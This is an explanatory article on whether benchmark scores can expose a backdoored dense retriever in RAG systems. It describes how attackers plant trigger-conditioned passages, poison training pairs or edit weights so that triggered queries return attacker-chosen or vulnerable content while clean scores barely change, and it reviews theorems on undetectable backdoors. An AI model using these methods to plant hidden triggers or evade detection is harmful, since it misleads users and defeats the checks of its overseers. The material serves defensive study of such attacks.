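# Can benchmark scores on clean queries reveal a backdoored retriever?

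## What is a backdoored retriever, and what does a benchmark score measure?

A retriever is the part of a search or question-answering system that picks a few passages from a large collection in response to a query. A retriever is backdoored if someone has altered its weights (the numbers set during training) so that it behaves normally until a query contains a hidden trigger, then returns what the attacker chose. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a topic or a pattern of grammatical errors. People mostly choose a retriever by its benchmark scores, which measure how high it ranks the correct passages for public test queries.

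### How a dense retriever works

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training, which goes out of date and has gaps. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a retriever, which fetches passages from an outside collection, such as Wikipedia or a company's manuals. The system puts these passages into the prompt with the user's question, and the language model writes its answer from both. Part of RAG's appeal is that an operator can add new passages without retraining the language model (Xue, Zheng et al., 2024, *BadRAG*).

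Most retrievers now in use are dense retrievers, also known as embedding models. A dense retriever represents each text as a single vector, a list of a few hundred to a few thousand numbers. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (Baidya, 2026) describes the steps. The operator splits long documents into passages. A neural network, the encoder, computes a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage and then combines these into one vector for the passage, often by averaging. The operator stores the passage vectors in an index. When a query comes in, the encoder turns it into a vector too, and the system looks for the passage vectors most similar to it.

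The usual measure of similarity is the inner product. Long, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers in Grammars*, write the score of a passage $p$ for a query $q$ as

$$s(q,p) = E_q(q)^{\top} E_p(p)$$

where $E_q$ and $E_p$ are the encoders for queries and passages. With vectors of only two numbers the sum is easy to do by hand. Say the query's vector is (0.8, 0.6) and three passages have the vectors (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their scores are 0.96, 0.80 and 0.60, and a retriever that returns the top two passages sends the first two to the language model. The number of passages returned is $k$, and the returned set is the "top k". Many systems use cosine similarity instead, which ignores the lengths of the vectors.

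Comparing a query with every vector takes too long once a collection reaches millions of passages, so large systems use an approximate index, which is much faster but slightly less accurate. Some also run a reranker, a slower but more accurate model that rescores the top results.

The encoder learns which texts to place close together from pairs of queries and correct passages. Contrastive training, the standard method, moves each query's vector towards the vector of its correct passage and away from the vectors of wrong ones. It does not require the paired texts to share meaning. A retriever that learned from tampered pairs can therefore place every query containing a certain word next to a passage the attacker chose, and the ranking step will return that passage like any other.

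### Scores for rankings and for answers

A retrieval test needs a collection, a set of queries, and relevance judgements, which list the passages that answer each query. Take an invented query, "What is the largest lake in Africa?", and suppose that the collection holds exactly three relevant passages. The retriever ranks them second, fourth and eighth:

| Rank | Passage | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|
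| 1 | The depth of Lake Tanganyika | no |
| 2 | Encyclopedia entry on Lake Victoria | yes |
| 3 | Holidays on Lake Malawi | no |
| 4 | Africa's lakes in order of area | yes |
| 5 | The Caspian Sea | no |
| 8 | Fishing report that calls Lake Victoria Africa's largest lake | yes |

With $k = 5$, four standard scores come out as follows.

Top-k accuracy is the share of queries for which at least one relevant passage appears in the top k:

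$$\text{Top-}k\text{ accuracy} = \frac{\text{queries with a relevant passage in the top } k}{\text{all queries}}$$

The lake query counts as a success, so it contributes 1.

Recall@k looks at how many of the relevant passages the retriever found:

$$\text{Recall@}k = \frac{\text{relevant passages in the top } k}{\text{all relevant passages}}$$

Here that is 2/3, or about 0.67. When every query has exactly one relevant passage, Recall@k and top-k accuracy are the same number.

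Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) depends only on the first relevant passage. If $\text{rank}_q$ is its position for query $q$, and $Q$ is the set of queries, then

$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\frac{1}{\text{rank}_q}$$

The lake query has a reciprocal rank of 1/2. If a second query had a relevant passage in first place, the MRR over the two would be (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75.

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG@k) gives credit for every relevant passage in the top k, and more credit the higher it stands. *LaPraDoR* (2022), a paper on a dense retriever, prints the formula for yes-or-no relevance, where $r_i$ is 1 if the passage at rank $i$ is relevant and 0 otherwise:

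$$\text{DCG@}k = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{r_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \text{nDCG@}k = \frac{\text{DCG@}k}{\text{IDCG@}k}$$

IDCG@k is the DCG of a perfect ranking. The passages at ranks 2 and 4 contribute 0.631 and 0.431, for a DCG of 1.062. A perfect ranking would put the three relevant passages first, giving an IDCG of 1 + 0.631 + 0.5 = 2.131. The nDCG@5 is therefore 1.062/2.131, or about 0.50.

None of the four scores depends on which irrelevant passages are retrieved. If an attacker's advertisement replaced the Lake Malawi page at rank 3, all four would stay the same. Long and colleagues therefore added a stricter score, safe retrieval accuracy, which counts a query as a success only if the top k contains the correct passage and none of the attacker's. In that example, it would fall from 1 to 0. Researchers can compute this score when they stage the attack themselves, but a buyer can't because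 it requires a list of the attacker's passages.

For a whole question-answering system, researchers can also score the final answers. Exact match (EM) gives 1 if the answer is identical to a reference answer, usually after lower-casing both and removing punctuation and articles, and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision, the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer:

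$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If the reference is "Lake Victoria" and the system answers "Lake Victoria in Uganda", exact match (EM) is 0, while precision is 2/4, recall is 2/2, and F1 is about 0.67. *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026), a study of backdoored retrievers inside search agents, uses both EM and F1. Papers print these scores as fractions or out of 100, and a "point" is one hundredth of the full scale.

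### BEIR and MTEB

Two public benchmarks dominate comparisons of retrievers. One is BEIR (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021), which combines 18 English datasets from nine kinds of retrieval: question answering, fact checking, biomedical search, news, tweets, arguments, duplicate questions, entities and citation prediction. The collections range from 3,633 to nearly 15 million documents, and the test sets from 49 to 13,145 queries. BEIR is designed for zero-shot testing, in which a retriever is tested on subjects and tasks for which it had no training data.

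Thakur and colleagues chose nDCG@10 because they wanted one score that would work for every dataset in BEIR. They rejected precision and recall because neither accounts for rank, and MRR because it cannot handle judgements with several grades of relevance. *Resources for Brewing BEIR* (2023), which supplies reference models for the benchmark, also reports recall@100.

The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) covers more than retrieval. *MTEB* (2022), the paper that launched it, describes eight types of task with up to 15 datasets each, including retrieval, clustering, classification and judging how similar two sentences are. *MMTEB* (2025), its multilingual expansion, lists 92 retrieval tasks for English alone, and MTEB's documentation now gives a total of more than 1,000 tasks. The list in MTEB's *Available Benchmarks* includes 14 of BEIR's 18 datasets, along with separate sets for code,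 law and medicine. Since its second version, which MTEB (2025) announced in October 2025, the software can also save the documents a model returns for each query, a far more detailed record than a leaderboard average.

People use these scores to choose models. *Maintaining MTEB*, by the benchmark's maintainers Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025), describes the public leaderboard as a way for businesses and other users to find a suitable model, and Baidya calls it the de facto reference for embedding models. The score is seldom the only criterion, and Baidya also considers the task, the length of the documents and how fast the answers must come. In Baidya's own retrieval tests, a commercial model, T3EM, had the best average nDCG@10, at 0.638. Baidya still recommended an open model, mE5-L, as the default because it answered far faster and cost nothing per query, though it scored up to 0.09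 lower. A buyer who follows that advice accepts a score several points below the best without suspecting a problem.

The maintainers check the scores. Anyone may submit results, but a submission needs a reference implementation, with links to the weights if the model is open, and must record the versions of the model, datasets and software. Other contributors can question odd results in public. Chung and colleagues also worry about models trained partly on the benchmark's own datasets, so they publish a zero-shot score, the fraction of the datasets on which a model did not train. These checks make it more likely that others can reproduce a score and that it reflects general ability, but none of them involves looking for a trigger.

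### Triggers, planted passages and the rates that go with them

A triggered query contains the backdoor's trigger and a clean query does not, so the same query can be clean for one backdoor and triggered for another. Xu and colleagues trained separate backdoors with the triggers "author" and "how". "How deep is Lake Victoria?" is a clean query for the first and a triggered query for the second. A very common trigger reaches more users but is also more likely to be discovered, a trade-off that Long and colleagues discuss.

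A planted passage is one that the attacker has put into the collection. Some planted passages are trigger-conditioned, meaning the attacker writes them so that even an unmodified retriever returns them only for triggered queries.

Two rates describe how well an attack works and how well it stays hidden. The attack success rate is the share of triggered queries that return at least one attacker-chosen passage in the top k. The false-trigger rate is the same share among clean queries. If 130 of 200 triggered queries return such a passage, the attack success rate is 65%, and if 4 of 1,000 clean queries do, the false-trigger rate is 0.4%. Long and colleagues call both rates the attack success rate, so readers have to check which group of queries each table row describes. Neither rate fits an attack that replaces good passages with poor ones, since it has no particular target passage. For such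 attacks, Xu and colleagues measure how far EM and F1 fall.

The clean drop compares two retrievers on ordinary queries. It needs a clean reference, a comparable retriever that is known to be untampered:

$$\text{clean drop} = \text{score of the clean reference} - \text{score of the suspect}$$

Both scores must come from the same clean queries. If the reference has an nDCG@10 of 0.520 and the suspect has 0.512, the clean drop is 0.008, or 0.8 points. The drop is negative when the suspect scores higher.

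### Three ways to mount the attack

An attacker can tamper with the collection, the weights, or both. The difference matters for detection because a benchmark run normally tests the weights on the benchmark's own collection, not the buyer's.

| Case | Weights | Collection | Example | Studied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | unmodified | contains trigger-conditioned passages | A question about Donald Trump's immigration policy returns a hostile planted passage, and the same question about Joe Biden does not | Xue and colleagues |
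| (b) | altered | contains planted passages | A question about the actor who plays Hagrid returns an advertisement for a skirt if the question has grammar mistakes | Long and colleagues |
| (c) | altered | untouched | Questions with the word "author" keep returning one document that the attacker picked from the existing collection | Xu and colleagues |

Case (a) requires no access to the buyer's model. The attacker downloads a copy of the same public retriever, tunes a few passages against it and publishes them on a site such as Wikipedia or Reddit, where they may be copied into collections that other people download. Strictly speaking, the retriever is not backdoored, but Xue and colleagues call the result a retrieval backdoor because users see the same behaviour.

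In case (b), the attacker doesn't have to change the weights directly either. Long and colleagues put grammatical errors into some of the training queries and their correct passages, and left every query paired with its correct passage. Anyone who trains a retriever on that data unknowingly produces the altered weights. The attacker then needs some ungrammatical passages in the collection for the retriever to find.

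Case (c) is a supply-chain attack. Training a retriever is expensive, so many teams download a finished one, and a malicious supplier can alter the weights before sharing them. A team may then run the model over a collection that outsiders can read but not edit, such as official technical documentation. Xu and colleagues show that the supplier can still push useful evidence far down the results, make one existing document appear repeatedly, or make a search agent search longer than necessary.

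*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, similarly separates test-time backdoors, in which the attacker can only add documents, from training-time backdoors, in which the attacker builds the trigger's effect into a model. Case (a) is a test-time backdoor, and cases (b) and (c) are training-time backdoors.

Suppose a company downloads a retriever, runs it on BEIR and gets the same nDCG@10 that the publisher reported, a good score for a model of its size. What can the company conclude about whether the retriever has a backdoor?

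## Why can a backdoor leave benchmark scores unchanged?

Good benchmark scores show that the retriever ranks passages well for the benchmark's queries in the benchmark's collection, but they are almost no evidence about whether it has a backdoor. An attacker who alters the weights trains the retriever to score well on clean queries as well as to carry out the attack. Few of the test queries, and often none, contain the trigger. The benchmark also uses its own collection, which lacks any passage the attacker planted elsewhere.

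### The attacker also trains for good clean scores

Training a model means adjusting its weights to make a number, the loss, as small as possible. For an honest retriever, contrastive training provides the loss. A backdoor needs another loss, which is small when triggered queries return what the attacker wants. Xu and colleagues add the two together:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{clean loss} + \lambda\times\text{attack loss}$$

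The clean loss is the ordinary retrieval loss on clean queries, and $\lambda$ sets how much the attack counts in training. With $\lambda = 0$, training is normal. With a very large $\lambda$, the clean loss hardly matters, so clean retrieval may get worse and an ordinary benchmark run could reveal the damage. The attacker wants a value in between, so that training optimises for good clean scores as well as for the attack. Any change to the weights that harms clean retrieval then raises the clean loss, and later training steps counteract it.

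The clean and attack terms train the same weights, so the clean term can limit the drop in clean scores but doesn't always eliminate it. In *TrojanRAG*, Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2024) use the same kind of sum, with one attack term for each trigger, and concede that the attack's updates inevitably reduce normal performance somewhat.

Poisoning the training data has much the same effect, even though the attacker never writes a loss. Long and colleagues assume that the victim trains with the standard contrastive loss on a mixture of clean and poisoned pairs. If a share $r$ of the pairs is poisoned, and one ignores how examples in the same batch affect each other, the average loss is

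$$(1-r)\times\text{clean loss} + r\times\text{loss on poisoned pairs}$$

Dividing the loss by $1-r$ doesn't change where its minimum is, and it gives the two-term sum again with $\lambda = r/(1-r)$. If 10% of the pairs are poisoned, $\lambda$ is about 0.11. The victim supplies the clean term by trying to train a good retriever.

Backdoor training can also change passage scores without changing benchmark scores, because benchmark scores depend only on the order of the passages. Xu and colleagues point out that adding the same amount to every passage's score doesn't affect the results, which change only when one passage overtakes another. In the earlier example, a query at (0.8, 0.6) gave the passages at (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (0, 1) scores of 0.96, 0.80 and 0.60. Suppose backdoor training moves that clean query to (0.78, 0.63). The scores become 0.97, 0.78 and 0.63, but the order stays the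 same, and so do nDCG, MRR and recall. Suppose also that adding the trigger word moves the query to (0, 1). The scores are then 0.80, 0 and 1, and the third passage ranks first.

Finally, BEIR and MTEB are public. An attacker can run them before releasing a model and throw away any version that scores badly.

### Few test queries contain the trigger

Each of the scores described earlier is an average over the test queries. Let $p$ be the share of test queries that contain the trigger. The average then splits into two parts:

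$$\text{measured score} = (1-p)\times\text{clean score} + p\times\text{triggered score}$$

Subtracting the backdoored retriever's measured score from that of a clean reference gives the fall that a tester would see:

$$\text{fall} = (1-p)\times\text{clean drop} + p\times\text{loss on triggered queries}$$

If the clean drop is zero, only the last term remains, and $p$ is usually small.

Xu and colleagues found that their trigger, "author", occurs naturally in 0.8% of questions in TriviaQA and 3.0% of those in MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. That is 8 and 30 questions in samples of 1,000. On a separate set of "author" questions for TriviaQA, one backdoored retriever lowered the search agent's F1 by about 16 points.

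Suppose, using rounded numbers, that the agent scores 72 on ordinary TriviaQA questions with either retriever. On "author" questions, it scores 83 with the original retriever and 67 with the backdoored one. The original's average is 0.992 × 72 + 0.008 × 83 = 72.09, and the backdoored retriever's is 0.992 × 72 + 0.008 × 67 = 71.96. The 16-point loss on the affected questions lowers the published score by only 0.13 points. The table repeats the calculation for other values of $p$, still assuming a 16-point loss.

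| Trigger and test set | Share of test queries, $p$ | Fall in the average |
|---|---|---|
| A rare token that no test query contains | 0 | 0 |
| "author" in the TriviaQA sample | 0.8% | 0.13 points |
| "author" in the MuSiQue sample | 3.0% | 0.48 points |
| An invented trigger found in one query in ten | 10% | 1.6 points |

The trigger would have to occur in about 63 of every 1,000 queries to move the average by one point. Even a backdoor that made the agent get all 8 "author" questions completely wrong would lower the TriviaQA average by only 0.66 points.

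The first row of the table is realistic, since Cheng and colleagues use strings such as "cf", "mn" and "tq" as triggers. If no test query contains the trigger, $p$ is zero and the measured score equals the clean score, however badly the retriever behaves on queries that do. Adding more test queries without the trigger doesn't change this. But ordinary users don't type "cf" either, so the attacker has to supply the triggered queries. For backdoors meant to catch unsuspecting users, Cheng and colleagues choose everyday phrases such as "Can you tell me?", which raises $p$.

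For a buyer, the relevant $p$ is the share of their own users' queries that contain the trigger, which can differ greatly from the benchmark's. Suppose a library installs the retriever and a fifth of its readers' questions contain "author". If the retriever loses the same 16 points on those questions, the library's average falls by 3.2 points, about 25 times the drop on TriviaQA.

Grammatical errors could produce a similar gap. Long and colleagues modelled their trigger on essays by learners of English, in which about 6% of the words contain an error. If each word in a ten-word question independently had a 6% chance of containing an error, the probability of at least one error would be $1 - 0.94^{10}$, or about 46%. This figure is only a rough guide because the error rate in search queries may differ from that in essays, but a test set of carefully edited questions would have a $p$ close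 to zero.

*Are You Copying My Model?* (2023) describes a deliberate backdoor that owners of embedding services can use as a watermark to protect their models. The owner counts how often words occur in a large body of text, picks trigger words of moderate frequency, and shifts the vectors of texts containing enough of them towards a secret target. A copy trained on the service's output inherits the watermark. Because the trigger words are only moderately common, the shift affects relatively few texts, and most customers' results stay the same.

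### The benchmark searches its own collection

A public benchmark fixes the test queries and the collection, so only the weights can make one retriever's score differ from another's. How this affects a tester depends on which of the three attacks described earlier took place.

In case (a), the attacker leaves the weights unmodified and only plants trigger-conditioned passages in the buyer's collection. The buyer's retriever is therefore the same model as the honest original. It computes the same vectors for the benchmark's queries and passages and returns the same rankings, so the public score is identical, apart from rounding and the approximations of a fast index. Dilution plays no part. Even a test set made up entirely of triggered queries would give the same score, because the benchmark's collection does not contain the planted passages.

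In case (b), the attacker has altered the weights and planted passages for the retriever to return. Long and colleagues added roughly 10,000 poisoned passages to the 21 million Wikipedia passages they searched, a share of 0.048%. The benchmark's own copy of Wikipedia has none of these, so even if a grammatical error in a test query triggers the backdoor, no attacker's passage can enter the top k and the attack success rate is zero. The altered weights might favour some innocent passages that contain errors, and might rank the correct passage slightly lower. But the advertisement for a skirt, the most obvious sign of the attack, can't appear.

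A public benchmark could reveal the harm directly only in case (c), because there the attacker changes nothing but the weights. The harm appears only if the test set contains a triggered query, so dilution is again a problem. The result can also depend on the benchmark's collection. In one attack, Xu and colleagues trained the retriever to return an existing Wikipedia article, on Pavia Cathedral, for every query containing "author". A benchmark of medical abstracts wouldn't contain that article, so no query could retrieve it. Their attack that buries useful evidence doesn't depend on a single document, so it would be more likely to do damage on an unfamiliar collection, although they ran their tests on Wikipedia.

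A buyer could instead run the retriever on its own collection, which would contain any planted passages, but would then have to write relevance judgements for its own queries. If those queries were all clean, the planted passages would mostly stay out of the results, as the attacker intended.

### A theorem on undetectable backdoors

For some backdoors, even a large and varied set of queries can't be relied on to include the trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank can easily check the model's accuracy on held-out applications, but the firm can deliver an accurate model and still keep a secret way of changing a few details in any application so that the model approves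 it.

Goldwasser and colleagues define an undetectable backdoor by comparing two training procedures. One is honest, and the other returns a classifier with a secret key that lets its holder turn any input into a very similar one that gets the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, can tell which procedure produced a given classifier. A black-box tester can only submit inputs and read the outputs, while a white-box tester also has the weights. The paper also defines a weaker tester, who learns only averages over the data, such as the expected loss. Someone reading a leaderboard is in roughly that position. A black-box tester can estimate such averages by sampling, so a backdoor that black-box testing can't detect can't be detected from benchmark scores either.

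The black-box construction uses digital signatures. A signature scheme gives its owner a secret key for signing messages and a public key with which anyone can check a signature. Without the secret key, nobody can forge a valid signature in a reasonable time. The construction then works as follows:

1. The attacker takes any trained classifier and adds a signature check that runs beside it.
2. The combined model treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature.
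3. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer that the message specifies.
4. Otherwise, it gives exactly the answer that the original classifier would have given.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this works for every training procedure, assuming that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and modern cryptography depends on them. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the two models differ. The models therefore get the same score on any test set that someone without the key could assemble, and $p$ in the dilution formula is effectively zero.

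A simpler version of the backdoor replaces the signature with a secret checksum of $n$ bits, which a given input passes by chance with probability $2^{-n}$. At $n = 40$, a test set of a million inputs has about a one-in-a-million chance of containing a trigger, and Goldwasser and colleagues have values such as 2,048 in mind. Someone who examines the network can discover the checksum backdoor and learn to use it. The signature version prevents others from using the backdoor, but someone who reads the weights may still be able to find the added check.

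The white-box result is stronger but covers far fewer models. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that passes the input through one layer of random weights and trains only the layer on top. The attacker runs the unmodified training algorithm on unaltered data and tampers only with the random numbers. Assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, no efficient tester can detect the backdoor, even with all the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another type of network with one hidden layer, under a different hardness assumption. They leave open whether these white-box backdoors can be made to survive further training.

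Under standard assumptions, classifiers can have backdoors that no efficient test can find. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't imply that every backdoor is hard to find.

### Do the proofs cover retrievers?

As they stand, the theorems do not cover retrievers. They concern models that output a category or a single number between −1 and 1. A retriever outputs a vector, and its results depend on how that vector compares with the vectors of all the passages in a collection.

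The signature construction looks easy to adapt to a retriever. A query encoder could return a vector chosen by the attacker for any query with a valid signature, and the original vector for all other queries. Every benchmark score would then stay the same. But in a short text query, a signature would probably look like a long string of random characters, which no user types by accident. The retriever backdoors discussed above mostly target ordinary users, and their triggers include "author", "Can you tell me?" and grammatical slips, which anyone can type. The proof requires that nobody can find a trigger without the key, so it doesn't rule out discovering these backdoors.

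The white-box theorem is further from practice. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that it covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, so a tester knows what clean weights look like. Modern retrievers are deep, pre-trained networks, and their weights have no known distribution. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to larger models using obfuscation, a cryptographic technique for hiding how a program works. Obfuscation is still too slow for practical use, and the scheme requires even honest models to contain obfuscated programs.

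The theory that comes closest to retrieval is by Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. Their backdoor makes a network give nearly the same output for two very different inputs. An attacker could use exactly that against an embedding model, to place an unrelated passage right next to a query. The network's first layer multiplies the input $x$ by a random matrix $A$ that has many more columns than rows. The attacker picks a secret vector $z$ whose entries are all +1 or −1, then draws $A$ so that $Az$ is almost zero. It follows that

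$$A(x+z) = Ax + Az \approx Ax$$

and the later layers, which receive almost the same numbers, produce almost the same output. With $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the backdoored and honest models differ statistically by roughly $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to smaller factors. No test can do better than that difference allows, however long it runs. The network's accuracy can't fall by more than that amount either.

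Bogdanov and colleagues tried this on an embedding model for 70,000 small pictures of clothing. A simple classifier using the embeddings reached about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. The embedding model's first layer had 256 rows and 784 columns, so $\sqrt{m/n}$ is about 0.57. The leading term of the bound guarantees very little at that size, and Bogdanov and colleagues leave a precise estimate to future work.

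Their proof also requires that the first layer stay frozen and random and that no later layer compress its input. A typical text retriever breaks both conditions, because it learns its first layer, a table with a vector for each token, and often averages all the token vectors into one. Adding $z$ also makes little sense for text, because changing a token's number by one step replaces it with an unrelated token, whereas changing a pixel's brightness by one step is barely visible.

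*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who teaches a model its trigger rule only through the labels of training examples cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. If training can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training.

Kaneko tested this on four language models. When the trigger depended on one secret position in a sequence of numbers, the backdoored models recognised new triggers with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85–93%. When it depended on a full secret key, both stayed at about 50%, which is chance. These models learned to give a fixed reply, so the argument would need to be adapted for a retriever. Kaneko's result also concerns working out the trigger rule, not detecting that a model has a backdoor.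 The defender must start with examples already known to trigger the backdoor, and a test set of clean queries has none.

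## How much do ranking scores change when a retriever is backdoored?

In most published experiments, backdooring a retriever lowers its score on clean queries by less than two points out of 100, and in some the score rises. Larger drops occur when the attacker targets many queries at once or does too little to protect clean retrieval. An attack that barely lowers the clean score can still be strong, and one such backdoor succeeded on at least 97% of triggered queries.

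### Poisoned training data

Long and colleagues tested their grammar-error backdoor on DPR (Dense Passage Retrieval), an early and widely used dense retriever. They trained one copy on clean question-passage pairs and another on the same pairs with errors added to 20% of them. Both copies searched the 21 million Wikipedia passages, including the 10,000 planted ones. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, top-5 accuracy on clean queries was 68.50% for the clean copy and 67.37% for the backdoored one. The backdoored copy scored one point lower on CuratedTREC, a difference of only about seven questions. It scored slightly higher on the other three datasets, by 0.24 points on WebQuestions and 0.58 on both TriviaQA and SQuAD. The average drop across all five datasets is 0.15 points.

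The attack worked much better on some datasets than on others. The share of ungrammatical queries that returned a planted passage in the top 5 was 8.79% on CuratedTREC, 12.50% on WebQuestions, 18.92% on Natural Questions, 41.89% on TriviaQA and 52.22% on SQuAD. On SQuAD, where DPR gets a correct passage into the top 5 for only about a third of clean queries, the backdoored retriever returned planted passages for ungrammatical queries more often than correct passages for clean ones. With 50 passages returned instead of 5, attack success ranged from 31% to 74%, while clean accuracy changed by −1.44 to +0.88 points.

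In an appendix, Long and colleagues repeat the experiment with Contriever, a retriever that first learns from unlabelled text, and train it for only 1,000 further steps. They report nDCG, recall and MRR on clean queries at four cut-offs each, and all twelve scores are lower for the backdoored version, though they call the two versions comparable. Recall@100 fell from 81.49 to 76.93, more than twice the drop in nDCG@10, which fell from 28.89 to 27.06, so a reader who checked only nDCG@10 would miss the larger loss. The attack was weaker than on most of the DPR datasets. Only 8.86% of ungrammatical queries returned a planted passage in the top 5, compared with 1.56% for the clean Contriever.

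Clop and Teglia (2024), in *Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation*, used a topic as the trigger, either Alzheimer's disease or nutrition. In their scenario, the victim fine-tunes (further trains) an existing retriever on the attacker's dataset, which pairs questions on that topic with one planted document. They trained only the query encoder of GTE-large, an open embedding model, so the passage vectors did not change. They scored the retriever by precision@k, the share of the top k passages that are relevant.

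On NFCorpus, a collection of 3,633 medical documents, precision@5 was 0.33 for the original model, 0.40 after fine-tuning on clean data, and 0.40 after fine-tuning on poisoned data for either topic. On HotpotQA, with more than five million passages, the figures were 0.24, 0.27 and 0.27. In the precision scores Clop and Teglia report, the backdoored and cleanly fine-tuned retrievers differ only in precision@1 on NFCorpus, where the Alzheimer's version scored 0.51 and the clean one 0.52. Rounding to two decimal places could hide a difference of almost 0.01. The planted document still reached the top 5 for 97% to 100% of triggered queries.

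### Edited weights

An attacker who has a good retriever can also edit its weights directly, without a poisoned dataset. *DisarmRAG* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses a particular question as the trigger. After the edit, that question retrieves a planted instruction that discourages the language model from correcting false information in the other passages. A small auxiliary network computes the weight change, and its training penalises changes in how the retriever handles unrelated queries.

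When each edit to Contriever targeted one question, the instruction reached the top 5 every time on all three datasets tested. On clean queries, nDCG@100 fell by 0.23 points on Natural Questions, 0.26 on HotpotQA and 0.37 on MS MARCO, a collection of web passages. Dai and colleagues also ran the edited retriever on 13 BEIR datasets, where nDCG@100 fell on ten and stayed the same on three, for an average drop of 0.4 points. They describe the difference on BEIR as below 1%, which fits that average but not every result. MRR fell by 2.0 points on FEVER, a fact-checking set, and rose by 2.8 on TREC-COVID, a biomedical set.

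Ranking scores drop more as the attacker adds targets to the same edit. On HotpotQA, the loss in nDCG@100 was 2.16 points with 5 targeted questions, 3.22 with 10, 4.29 with 20 and 4.64 with 25. At 25 targets it was 1.36 points on Natural Questions and 2.62 on MS MARCO. Each targeted question needs its own change to the weights, and the changes for unrelated questions can conflict. Dai and colleagues remove the conflicting parts during training, but ordinary queries are still affected more with each added target. With 25 targets, five of the nine ranking scores they list lost less than two points, but all three on HotpotQA lost more than four, including 5.15 for MRR. The instruction still reached the top 5 for 95% to 100% of the targeted questions.

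Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems*, edited 100 targets at once into two popular open retrievers, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and BGE-M3. Each target question had five malicious passages, which were relevant enough that even the unmodified Qwen3 retriever put an average of 2.65 of them in the top 5 on Natural Questions. After the edit, the average rose to 4.93.

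Liu and colleagues measure the effect on other queries as the absolute change in the average number of correct passages in the top 5, which doesn't show whether that number rose or fell. Across the two retrievers and three datasets, the change ranged from 0.0024 to 0.0209 passages per query. If every query had exactly one correct passage, the largest change would equal 2.09 points in Recall@5.

### Backdoors in code search

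A code retriever finds program snippets that match a description in plain English. *Backdooring Neural Code Search* (2023) introduced BadCode, an attack that makes the retriever favour snippets with a certain rare fragment in a function or variable name when the query contains a trigger, which is a common word such as "file". Averaged over two retrievers and three trigger words, MRR fell from 0.9277 to 0.9233 when the attacker used one fragment, and to 0.9178 with a mixture of five. The attack was weak by the paper's main measure, lifting snippets from halfway down the ranking into the top 5 for only 1.58% of triggered queries, though the figure was 40.06% for snippets that started in eleventh place.

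*Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports very different results. Li and colleagues reran BadCode alongside their own attack, VenomRACG, planting ten vulnerable snippets in a collection of about 22,000 Python snippets. The clean retriever had an MRR of 0.614. VenomRACG raised it to 0.659 with the trigger "given", 0.657 with "file" and 0.669 with "get", and between 37% and 50% of triggered queries returned a vulnerable snippet in the top 5. BadCode scored 0.652 with "given" and 0.642 with "get", but only 0.543 with "file". Li and colleagues conclude that BadCode damages retrieval, with MRR falling below 0.55, but their figures show this for only one of the three trigger words.

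*Training on Clean Data but Getting Backdoored Models*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Software Engineering, studies an attacker who backdoors a general code encoder before users fine-tune it on clean data. The fine-tuned models inherit the backdoor. Across three encoders and three software engineering tasks, performance fell by 1.26% on average and the attack succeeded 91.62% of the time. Because the 1.26% combines several tasks, it can't be read as a drop in nDCG or MRR, but it is about the same size as the ranking drops above.

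### The results side by side

The table shows the main results, with all scores out of 100. It omits the figures from Liu and colleagues because they use a different measure, and *RAGLeak* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) because it backdoors the language model that writes the answer rather than the retriever.

| Attack | Retriever and test | Clean reference | Backdoored | Clean drop | Attack success, top 5 |
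|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | DPR, Natural Questions, top-5 accuracy | 68.50 | 67.37 | 1.13 | 18.9% |
| Same | DPR, WebQuestions, top-5 accuracy | 59.50 | 59.74 | −0.24 | 12.5% |
| Same | DPR, CuratedTREC, top-5 accuracy | 69.88 | 68.88 | 1.00 | 8.8% |
| Same | DPR, TriviaQA, top-5 accuracy | 70.51 | 71.09 | −0.58 | 41.9% |
| Same | DPR, SQuAD, top-5 accuracy | 33.48 | 34.06 | −0.58 | 52.2% |
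| Same | Contriever, nDCG@10 | 28.89 | 27.06 | 1.83 | 8.9% |
| Same | Contriever, Recall@100 | 81.49 | 76.93 | 4.56 | 8.9% |
| Clop and Teglia | GTE-large, NFCorpus, precision@5 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 97–100% |
| Dai and colleagues, 1 target | Contriever, HotpotQA, nDCG@100 | 52.89 | 52.63 | 0.26 | 100% |
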